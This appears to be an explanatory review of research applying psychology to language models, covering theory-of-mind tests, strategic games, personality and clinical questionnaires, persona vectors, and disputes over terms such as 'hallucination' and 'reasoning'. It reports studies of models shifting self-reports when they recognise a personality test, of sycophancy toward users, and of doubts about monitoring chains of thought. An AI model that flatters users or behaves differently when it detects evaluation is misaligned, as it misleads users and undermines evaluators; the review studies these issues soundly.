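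The results with photographs and code show that "outdated-record heads" would be a better name for these heads than "belief heads", which researchers could easily have chosen if they had tested only belief stories. People also seem to solve the task differently. In brain-imaging studies, an area called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though some researchers dispute the interpretation.

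The model could still have a theory of mind, because a general mechanism can track beliefs when the record it checks is a belief, just as someone can use ordinary arithmetic to count votes. The more specific part of theory of mind is knowing how people come to believe things, for example that Alice learns of the move if she sees it. Prakash and colleagues found evidence of something like this in their own belief tasks. A signal based on whether one character could see another's actions controlled whether the model updated the first character's belief to include the change.

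Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that the model has parts that deal only with beliefs. Their stories were short and regular, and each had only one change. They also did not test second-order beliefs, such as what Alice thinks Bob believes, or whether the same heads matter in the harder stories that models used to fail.

### Adapting to another player

In everyday life, people use what they infer about others to decide what to do. In a 2025 position paper, Riemer and colleagues distinguished "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. A player who correctly predicts that an opponent will choose rock, then plays scissors, shows literal but not functional theory of mind. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* that Riemer and colleagues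 found models could predict well without adapting well.

False-belief stories test only prediction, so *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games. Mentalization means inferring what others believe and intend. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that learned from the player's choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect the player's expectations. The researchers also told some models to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

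| Player | Average payoff | Payoff when told to predict first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.284 | 0.448 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 0.502 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 0.556 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | – | – |
| People | 0.545 | – | – |

Payoffs run from 0 to 1. Without the instruction, GPT-5 did about as well as people. The other models improved a great deal with it, but some of the improvement probably came from no longer making the same choice over and over, which an opponent can easily exploit. DeepSeek changed its choice in only 0.4 percent of rounds without the instruction and in 39 percent with it. Gemini's payoff rose even though its predictions were worse than a coin toss, so higher payoffs don't necessarily show that the models had the ability and needed a reminder to use it.

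The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed as letters for the models. Players faced three programs: the simplest did not reason about the player, the next anticipated the player's moves, and the most sophisticated also accounted for the player anticipating its own moves. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three, and it did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

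This is much better evidence of functional theory of mind than a story about popcorn, because the player has to keep adjusting to an opponent. But the comparison favoured GPT-5, because its prompt listed the last ten rounds and it had unlimited time, while people had to rely on memory and had three seconds per move. The opponents were also programs with no beliefs, so any player could win by finding regularities in their moves, although the people thought they were playing against another person. Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models of different strategies to the choices, and strategies that represent the opponent's reasoning described GPT-5's choices best. However, a different computation inside GPT-5 could produce the same pattern of choices.

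Models have done less well when they have to keep track of what several players know. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Lupu and colleagues tested language models on Decrypto, a game of giving clues that teammates should understand and opponents should not. The models did worse than people, and worse than simple programs that only compared the meanings of words.

Sohail and colleagues finished collecting their data in October 2025, two months after GPT-5 came out, so their results may well understate what the models of late 2026 can do. Games are a better way to test the newer models than the Sally–Anne story, which is discussed in nearly every model's training data. For a fair comparison, experimenters could show people and models the same record of past rounds. They could also change the opponent's strategy halfway through a game, without warning, and measure how quickly each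 player responds.

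## Do personality questionnaires measure anything in a language model?

Unlike false-belief questions, personality questionnaires have no right answers, so researchers can't mark a model's responses wrong. People rate statements such as "I am the life of the party" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a psychologist averages the ratings into a score for each trait. A language model will also pick a number for every statement, so it gets a score even if nothing in the model corresponds to the trait.

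### Where the Big Five come from

The best-known questionnaires cover five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Psychologists found them by starting from the lexical hypothesis, the idea that ordinary language has words for the most important differences between people. They had many people rate themselves or others on adjectives, then used factor analysis to find which ratings rise and fall together.

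Suppose a thousand people rate themselves on four adjectives. The ratings for "talkative" and "energetic" correlate 0.6, and so do those for "responsible" and "hardworking", but correlations between the two pairs are close to zero. Factor analysis explains this pattern with two unobserved traits. It treats each answer as

answer = α + λ × trait + ε

where α is a baseline, ε is noise and λ, the loading, is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If all quantities are on a standard scale, two items that share a trait should correlate by the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.75, for example, give 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

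*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) describes how psychologists turn such results into a test. They write items, collect answers from a sample of the people the test is for, and keep the items that load strongly on one trait and weakly on the others. Then they check the selection on a new sample.

The Big Five are dimensions along which people differ from each other. An extravert, for example, is someone more outgoing than most. If everyone gave identical answers to a personality questionnaire, there would be no correlations from which to derive the factors.

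### One model, many answers

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual or a population from which each prompt draws a different individual. When they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a Big Five questionnaire without further instructions, the answers to most items did not vary, even at settings that make the output more random.

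Researchers therefore have to create the variation. Some put a short description of a person before each item, such as "I am a vegan. I practice yoga daily." Others raise the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) or supply a random first answer and let the model continue from there.

When a model answers as the different people described in its prompts, the correlations between its answers show how it adjusts them to a character. If temperature alone makes the answers vary, the correlations show which answers happen to change together, as if one person had taken the same test 400 times. Correlations within one person need not match those between people. Fast typists, for instance, may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, even though each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

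A high extraversion score could support three different claims:

- **The model has the trait.** It behaves like an extravert in many situations without anyone asking it to.
- **The model can portray the trait.** When someone tells it to play an extravert, it answers and writes like one.
- **The score predicts behaviour.** Models with higher scores act differently in ways that researchers can check.

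A model that convincingly adopts a personality on a questionnaire has shown only that it can portray that personality, as an actor can portray a murderer. A questionnaire score could also predict a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the trait it is meant to measure. For example, a model that agrees with every statement on a questionnaire might also agree with whatever its users say.

### The case for measurement

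In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) argued in detail that the scores can be meaningful. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires (300 and 44 items) and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. The models rated each item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The team varied the prompts by combining 50 short self-descriptions (such as "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the rating scale, for 1,250 combinations in total.

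The team then checked whether the two questionnaires agreed about each trait (convergent validity). They required this agreement to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average (discriminant validity).

| Model | Trained to follow instructions? | Average correlation for the same trait | Average lead over different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | 0.05 | −0.24 |
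| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Models that had only learned to predict text failed, while large models with further training did well. Their scores also related to other tests much as people's do. For example, higher agreeableness went with lower aggression. But the traits still overlapped. In Flan-PaLM 540B, scores for different traits had an average absolute correlation of about 0.39.

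Agreement between two questionnaires is weaker evidence of a personality trait in a language model than in a person. A model that has learned word meanings can rate "talkative" and "the life of the party" alike for any given character, because both describe similar people. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves suggest that the models' scores improve for the same reasons as their reading comprehension and ability to follow instructions.

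They also tried to change the scores, using 104 adjectives and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to request nine levels of each trait. In 11 of 12 models, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Flan-PaLM 540B's typical score rose by 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest requested levels.

The team also had four models write social media posts under the same personality prompts and used software to estimate personality from the text. Questionnaire scores correlated 0.67 on average with these estimates, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The comparison is misleading because nobody had told those people what personality to have. If the requested level correlated 0.9 with the questionnaire score and 0.75 with the estimate from the posts, the prompt alone would produce a correlation of about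 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.68 between the score and the estimate.

These results are strong evidence that large models can portray a personality consistently, in questionnaires and in prose, but little evidence of what a model is like when nobody assigns it a character. The 2025 journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, states in its abstract that the style of models' responses can "mimic" human traits. Serapio-García used the same verb in *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge.

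*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also reports good validity, but for a questionnaire about technology rather than personality. Its 13 items cover whether the respondent finds Amazon's product recommendations useful and easy to understand, and whether they will keep buying from Amazon. The researchers ran each of four models 500 times. In each run, they chose the first question at random and filled in a random answer, and the model then answered the remaining questions with the earlier answers in view.

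Answers to related items were about as strongly correlated as in a sample of 248 people, except in the oldest Llama model. But the same would be expected from a model that picks its first answer at random and keeps its later answers consistent with it. In people, ease of use had a much larger effect on the intention to buy than usefulness did (0.65 against 0.22), while in all four models usefulness had the larger effect (0.46 against 0.30 in GPT-4o). Li and colleagues still counted the models as consistent with people because all the effects were positive and statistically significant. Language models don't shop, so their answers can at most show what they have learned about shoppers.

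### Agreeing with opposite statements

Personality questionnaires usually include statements that describe opposite ends of the same trait. Someone who agrees with "I am outgoing" should disagree with "I am reserved". Before averaging the answers, which here are on a 1-to-5 scale, psychologists reverse the scores for statements like "I am reserved" by subtracting them from 6, so a 4 becomes a 2.

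If a model answers 4 to both statements, its scores are 4 and 2, because one statement is reverse-scored. The average of 3 looks like moderate extraversion, but the model has agreed with two contradictory descriptions of itself.

| Respondent | "I am outgoing" | "I am reserved" | Reversed score | Average | Agree bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate person | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Outgoing person | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
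| Model that agrees with both | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Model that strongly agrees with both | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The last column shows agree bias, a measure that Sühr and colleagues used in 2023. It is the average score on ordinary items minus the average score on reversed items, after the reversed items' scores are flipped. Sühr and colleagues compared three models with more than a million people who had taken a 50-item Big Five questionnaire online. The people's average agree bias was close to 0. GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than that of 89 percent of the people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached 1.5.

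Average scores alone would hide all this, and matching them is a very easy test to pass. Sühr and colleagues point out in a 2025 paper that people's average scores on one standard Big Five questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a program that gives the same answer to every item will look fairly human.

### Scores that depend on the presentation

A person's extraversion score should not depend on whether "strongly agree" is at the top or the bottom of the list of answers. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposes this as a minimum requirement for using personality tests on models. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) checks whether existing tests meet it, and whether changing the prompt or paraphrasing the items affects the scores.

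*Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) reports that changing how the questions were presented significantly changed the scores of ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models on every trait. Because the questions have no correct answers, nobody can say which presentation gives the right score, and the result depends partly on which one the tester chooses.

A model's answers also depend on how many questions it is given at once. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's answers described it much more favourably when a batch contained 20 questions.

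| Trait | GPT-4's score, one question at a time | Twenty at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average shift was 1.2 human standard deviations, enough to move a person from the human average to a score higher than about 88 percent of people.

Salecha and colleagues suspect that the models recognise a personality test and give the answers people approve of. After five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify that the questions came from a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one shifted its answers toward the approved ones about as much as showing it five questions at once. Reversing every item roughly halved the shift, so a tendency to agree may explain part of it but not all. Larger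 and more recent models tended to shift more, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

### Do the five factors appear?

If a questionnaire measures the same traits in models as in people, the models' answers should show the same pattern of factor loadings as people's answers. This is the usual test of measurement invariance.

Sühr and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 different characters. The items form five clean groups in people's answers, but they did not in any of the models' answers. Only GPT-4 showed even a limited tendency to give opposite answers to opposite statements.

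The team also measured how well the expected structure fits the answers, using an index where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 or more is acceptable. With each trait divided into three narrower ones, as the questionnaire's designers intended, people's answers scored 0.90 and the models' scored between 0.39 and 0.61. With all five traits in one analysis, even people's answers scored only 0.71, and the models' scored at most 0.58. People's answers reach an acceptable fit, or come very close, once the analysis allows for a general tendency to agree, but that analysis produced no solution for the models' answers.

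Common reliability statistics did not reveal the problem. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to a scale's items correlate, was as high as 0.94 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people. But alpha can be high even when the scales don't measure separate traits. If a cheerful character makes the model give more favorable answers on every trait, items will correlate across scales as well as within them.

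*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared the answers of 365 British people and three GPT models on two personality questionnaires, one covering six broad traits and the other dark traits such as sadism. Each model took the questionnaires about 400 times at varying temperatures. The people's answers to the first questionnaire roughly fit its expected structure. In the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, so it reflected the direction of the wording rather than the content of the statements. The newest model, GPT-4 Turbo, gave the same answer to some items every time, which made the analysis impossible.

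Their data also show how average scores can mislead. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on "sadistic cruelty", which could be mistaken for a safety problem. Across runs, its cruelty scores correlated positively with its scores for honesty and humility (0.40), whereas in people the correlation is negative (−0.33). The scores are therefore unlikely to measure either cruelty or humility in the model.

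Peereboom and colleagues varied only the temperature, so their failure to find human-like factors is weak evidence about how a model portrays different characters. They acknowledge that this kind of analysis cannot recover a model's traits if the model resembles an individual, though they would still expect cruelty and honesty to be negatively related. The example of the typists shows that even this relationship is uncertain.

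Sühr and colleagues did vary the characters, so their results conflict more directly with those of Serapio-García's team. They suggest that the 300-item questionnaire may work better than theirs, or that the PaLM models may be better at imitating a range of people. The two teams also emphasised different checks. Serapio-García and colleagues mainly correlated whole trait scores, which can correlate well even when individual items do not group as they do in people.

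### Do the scores predict behaviour?

A questionnaire with the wrong structure could still be useful if it predicted what a model does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, they decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing points for bad ones. Another tested whether they would give in to a user by having them answer a moral dilemma, then showing it to them again with the user's opposing opinion.

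Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 percent ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50 percent by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82 percent of its links in the expected direction.

Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable and tested how well the models' answers predicted whether this instruction was present. In one analysis, each extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the instruction was present by about 52, with the other trait scores held constant. An extra standard deviation of giving in to the user multiplied the odds by only 1.03, which is no detectable effect. An instruction to show self-control likewise changed the models' self-reports but not how many risks they took with the cards.

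The first of these findings is weaker evidence against the questionnaires than it seems, because Han and colleagues compared small differences in each model's answers across 27 combinations of prompt, temperature and repetition. If one person took a questionnaire 27 times, the small changes in their score would probably not predict their behaviour either. A better test would compare many models whose scores clearly differ.

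The experiment with instructions avoids this objection because the instructions changed the self-reports a great deal. The same pattern appeared with self-control and risk. Their connection is more obvious than the one between agreeableness and abandoning a moral opinion under pressure, which an agreeable person might not do.

These results are compatible with the finding that models' social media posts matched their questionnaire scores. A model told to be extremely agreeable can use that instruction both to rate statements and to choose a friendly tone. The instruction doesn't cover whether to turn over another card, which is a different kind of task. The questionnaire may therefore predict how a model will sound in a role better than what it will decide. Models that reason step by step before answering might apply an instruction to their decisions more reliably, but Han and colleagues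 did not test them.

### Clinical questionnaires

Some researchers have given models questionnaires that clinicians use to assess mental disorders. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) adapted the MMPI-2, a set of 567 true-or-false statements. The MMPI-2 has the advantage of validity scales, which detect careless or dishonest answers. These scales flagged the model Falcon-7B Instruct, which had answered "true" 96 percent of the time, and the team excluded it. An average score on a Big Five questionnaire could easily have hidden the same behaviour.

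For each of 15 scales, such as anxiety and depression, the team added sentences to a character description to make the characteristic weaker or stronger. One description for depression included "I negatively evaluate my own prospects and abilities". With the strongest descriptions, large models' scores moved in the expected direction 98 to 100 percent of the time.

Vasiliuk and colleagues concluded that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that models can portray a depressed character well enough for the questionnaire to detect it. The scores themselves also mean something different from a patient's. The team converted them with the usual formula,

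T = 50 + 10 × (score − average) / standard deviation

but took the average and standard deviation from the answers of 41 language models, because these differed so much from people's. A score of 70 on the depression scale, which is high for a patient, here means two standard deviations above the average for language models playing characters.

Vasiliuk and colleagues also report that models with higher depression scores changed their answers to a set of quiz questions more often as the tone of the request varied from polite to rude. The rank correlation was 0.78 for one set of questions, but on a second set the answers stayed consistent. If the scale were not named for depression, this would be only a possible link between two kinds of unstable answers. They say they do not intend the test to diagnose psychological conditions.

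*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) drew more attention by treating ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. The chatbots answered open questions about their past and then completed clinical questionnaires, and some of their scores exceeded the cut-offs for disorders in people. Grok and Gemini described their training as something like a painful childhood. The paper does not claim that the models suffer, but suggests that such consistent accounts are more than role-play.

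One objection is that a therapist's questions prompt a model to answer like a patient. Its training data include many accounts of therapy and descriptions of how companies train models, and it can combine the two into a coherent story, so coherence is poor evidence of an inner conflict. The scores also depended on how the questions were presented. When ChatGPT and Grok were given a whole questionnaire at once, they often identified it and reported few symptoms. Similarly, GPT-4 described itself more favourably when it was given Big Five questions in longer batches. Clinical cut-offs come from studies of patients, and nobody has shown that they separate troubled models from healthy ones.

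### Looking for traits in a model's activity

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used a method that does not depend on a model's description of itself. They identified activation vectors, which they called persona vectors, for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. To find each vector, they had a model answer the same questions under instructions that encouraged the trait and under instructions that discouraged it, then took the difference in average activity between the two conditions. Han and colleagues mention such methods as a possible way to change behaviour where instructions to adopt a personality fail.

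A persona vector has two advantages over a questionnaire score. Researchers can read it while the model does ordinary work, without giving the model a test to recognise or answer. They can also use it to steer the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

It is still unclear whether the vector represents the trait it is named after, because the method starts with a model that is following instructions to display that trait. The vector might instead represent the act of playing a character, or some other difference between the two sets of instructions.

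Researchers could use Han and colleagues' tasks to compare sycophancy vectors directly with questionnaires. They could measure a model's sycophancy vector and its self-reported agreeableness before it sees the user's opinion on a moral dilemma, then check which better predicts whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

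## Does psychological vocabulary inflate claims?

Readers who see the term "sycophancy vector" will probably assume that it represents sycophancy, although the researchers who named it cannot yet rule out other interpretations. Critics have warned about such wishful mnemonics since McDermott's essay, mostly by giving examples. Whether the vocabulary does harm depends on how common it is, whether it changes what readers believe, and whether it changes what researchers study. Each of these three questions needs its own evidence, because a word can spread through thousands of papers without misleading anyone.

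### How common is it?

A list of words such as "think" and "believe" would miss a sentence like "the model struggles with long documents". Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *ANTHROSCORE*, avoided word lists by using pronouns. English speakers generally call a person "he" or "she" and a machine "it". The researchers hide the system's name in a sentence, have the language model RoBERTa guess the missing word, and compute

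A = log(P_human / P_non-human)

Here P_human is the total probability of human pronouns such as "he" and "she", P_non-human is the total probability of pronouns such as "it", and the logarithm is natural.

One abstract says that "the system must decide whether to admit" a job or reject it. If RoBERTa, with "the system" hidden, gave human pronouns a probability of 0.6 and non-human pronouns 0.2, the score would be the log of their ratio, log 3, or about 1.10. Swapping the probabilities would give −1.10, and equal probabilities would give 0. Most sentences about technology score far lower. The average in a random sample was −3.28, which corresponds to non-human pronouns being about 27 times as likely as human ones.

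To validate the score, two of the researchers judged 400 sentences for anthropomorphism without seeing the scores. The sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. But the score depends on how a sentence frames the system, which can differ from what the sentence claims. Cheng and colleagues' examples of high scores include a news sentence saying that large language models "don't actually think", while their examples of low scores include a sentence saying that AI models can mimic human cognition.

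Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to sentences about a "model", "system", "algorithm" and the like in the abstracts of 601,964 computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023. The average score tended to rise over time, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between year and score. In a separate set of 55,185 computational linguistics papers, the correlation was 0.63. Papers about language models scored higher than others, and news headlines about the papers scored higher than the abstracts.

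Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, collected more than 200,000 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024 and applied the score to the 158,847 that mentioned a system, network or model. They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above 0. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent in December 2024. Among papers that mentioned large language models, it rose from just over 40 percent to 48 percent.

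This count would also go up if abstracts contained more sentences about models, even if nobody's style changed. Suppose each such sentence has a 10 percent chance of scoring above 0, independently of the others. An abstract with three of them has a 27 percent chance of counting as anthropomorphic, and an abstract with five has a 41 percent chance.

The rising scores are also only weak evidence that papers have become more misleading. The verbs typical of high-scoring sentences include "deceive" and "struggle", but also "learn" and "train", which have ordinary technical meanings in this field. The systems have changed too, and chat programs that answer questions and follow instructions are hard to describe without verbs that usually have a person as their subject.

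### Does it change what readers believe?

Few controlled experiments have tested this, and the main ones recruited members of the public, so they say little about how experts respond.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, such as two shopping assistants. In each pair, one product, picked at random, had a description in human terms and the other had a plainer one. When asked which product they would trust for themselves, people chose the one with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985 (51 percent), which does not differ significantly from an even split.

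The wording did seem to matter for some products, such as recommendation systems and personal assistants, where people preferred the human-like descriptions. But Inie and colleagues made many such comparisons, and a few would reach significance by chance. The design could also hide a small effect, because the two products in a pair did different things. One participant gave a reason unrelated to the wording, saying they would sooner trust AI to transport goods than to transport people.

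Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, compared texts on the same subject that differed only in language. Participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Those given the human-like version read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

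Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

Hou and colleagues had another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to check whether reading in one sitting could change people's minds. This group made up 97 of the 815 participants in the final analysis. They came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, and the data were about 147,000 times as likely if their views had changed as if they had not. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, but that result is less certain because the questions on testing differed before and after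 the reading.

The experiment leaves open whether years of exposure have an effect. Its questions were also mostly about AI's consequences, and a reader who came to believe that language models think might not change their mind about whether AI will replace teachers.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. All 470 participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

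| Capacities | Average rating after the companion video | Average rating in the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, and they found it again with 604 people nine months later. However, the videos differed in more than vocabulary, because only the companion video presented language models as having intentions. The results are therefore compatible with Hou and colleagues' finding. People seem to change their beliefs when a text or video makes a different claim, and much less when it makes roughly the same claim in more human words.

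In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who watched the companion video trusted the models' output less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77), although critics often fear that human-like descriptions make people trust AI too much. In the second experiment, the machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

Some findings fit the critics' fears better. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), describes a study by Petersen and Almor in which presenting AI as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. The review also discusses a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice. That correlation doesn't show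 that believing ChatGPT was intelligent made people trust it, because good advice from it in the past might have increased both the belief and the trust.

### Does it change what researchers study?

The evidence on this question consists mostly of examples. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticise what they call suggestive definitions. A researcher coins a technical term that has an everyday meaning, and readers accept the everyday associations although nobody has argued for them. Their examples include techniques named "curiosity" and "fear", a task named "reading comprehension", and a model component named "thought vectors".

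Lipton and Steinhardt argue that once a psychological term has a technical meaning, every later paper will confuse readers whether it uses the term or replaces it. Amayuelas and colleagues had this problem when they proposed stricter conditions for curiosity, because other researchers had used the word for simple reward bonuses for decades. Lipton and Steinhardt would still keep some psychological language, because a properly qualified comparison can tell readers where an idea came from.

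The benchmark names that Mitchell criticises carry associations in the same way. The human scores that programs beat on these benchmarks usually came from people doing paid online tasks, and the questions covered only a narrow part of what a name like "reading comprehension" suggests.

Mitchell also suspects that this shorthand affects how experts think. In one of her examples, David Silver, who led the research on the Go program AlphaGo, said that the program "thought it would win" only towards the end of a match. This example is weaker, because AlphaGo did estimate its chances of winning. Silver's remark stays true if "thought it would win" becomes "estimated that it would probably win". To show that the wording misled Silver, Mitchell would need to identify a mistaken prediction or a badly chosen experiment that resulted from it.

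Researchers have at least sometimes drawn conclusions that a name made tempting, as when they treated attention weights as explanations. Even in that case, nobody can test whether they would have drawn the same conclusion if the weights had been called something else.

### The dispute over "hallucination"

Researchers commonly say that a language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of the word and that some health scientists consider it inappropriate. In people, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, but a model can produce a false sentence without perceiving anything. Freire and colleagues review three proposed replacements for the term.

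| Term | What it suggests about a false answer |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model perceived something that was not there. |
| Confabulation | The model filled a gap with an invention, without trying to deceive. |
| Bullshit | The model produced the answer without any concern for whether it was true. |
| Mirage | The user saw knowledge or reliability that was not there. |

Each replacement term has its own associations, which could point developers towards different remedies. "Hallucination" suggests an occasional malfunction, so developers might look for a sign of it inside the model. If they call the error "bullshit", which suggests that the model produces true and false answers in the same way, they might prefer to check every answer against an outside source. They can test which remedy works, whatever they call the error.

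### The dispute over "reasoning"

Before they answer, many current models write a long text that researchers call a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) accepts that writing this text improves answers, but objects to the assumption that a user can read it as an account of how the model found the answer.

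Their main evidence comes from small models that learned to find paths through mazes. The training data contained each maze, the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the resulting path. The researchers then trained other models on data that paired each maze with the search steps for a different maze. These models did as well as the originals or better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps, so a consistent pattern seems to have mattered more than correct content. In related experiments with Llama and Qwen models, training on wrong intermediate steps with right answers worked better than training on correct steps.

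These experiments show that intermediate text can help a model without being a valid derivation. They are weaker evidence about large models that develop their own traces during reinforcement learning, because the experimenters supplied the text. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so it does not specifically encourage valid steps. In their maze experiments, reinforcement learning improved the answers without necessarily improving the steps.

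Kambhampati and colleagues also blame the name for specific research decisions. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces. DeepSeek trained it further to make the traces readable, and they say its accuracy fell. Other researchers treated longer traces as a sign of more thinking, but one of the small maze models produced extremely long traces on a grid with no walls, where the search algorithm would have needed very few steps.

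The name may have encouraged these decisions, but there are other reasons to want readable traces. For example, some safety researchers want to monitor them for signs of bad behaviour. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) advises against relying on such monitoring in safety-critical uses until there is better evidence that the traces correspond to a model's internal computations. Calling the traces "intermediate tokens" would not settle the disagreement over whether to rely on them.

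Kambhampati and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a model's trace or a summary of it accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw only the answer. That harm comes from showing the text and would not necessarily disappear if the text were called something else. To measure the effect of the name, an experimenter could show everyone the same text, labelled "reasoning" for half of them and "intermediate output" for the rest.

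The critics' claims can also become exaggerated as others repeat them. Freire and colleagues credit Kambhampati's team with showing that human-centred terms led experts to overestimate AI. The team argued this from examples of research they consider misguided, but did not test what experts believe.

Researchers can also understate what models can do. Shojaee and colleagues argued in 2025 that the accuracy of "reasoning" models collapses on sufficiently complex problems, and concluded that the models cannot think. Wilson points out that this conclusion doesn't follow, because people can think and they also fail when problems become too complex.

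### The case for psychological terms

*Machine Psychology*, by Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues, defends the use of psychology on the grounds that the behaviour of large models is often too complex to predict from what researchers know about their internal workings. A psychological construct can be more useful than that knowledge if it predicts how a model will respond to new situations and where it will fail. For example, psychologists have found that people reason more accurately about believable situations than unbelievable ones, even when the logic is the same. Dasgupta and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Someone who thought of the models only as calculating machines would have had less reason to look for it.

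Hagendorff and colleagues attach conditions to the defence. They want researchers to state in advance how a model should behave if it has a certain ability and if it lacks it, and to use controls that rule out other explanations. They are wary of asking a model to describe itself. They also report that many human-like biases in earlier models had largely disappeared from the models of 2024, so a prediction borrowed from human psychology can stop working when developers release a new model.

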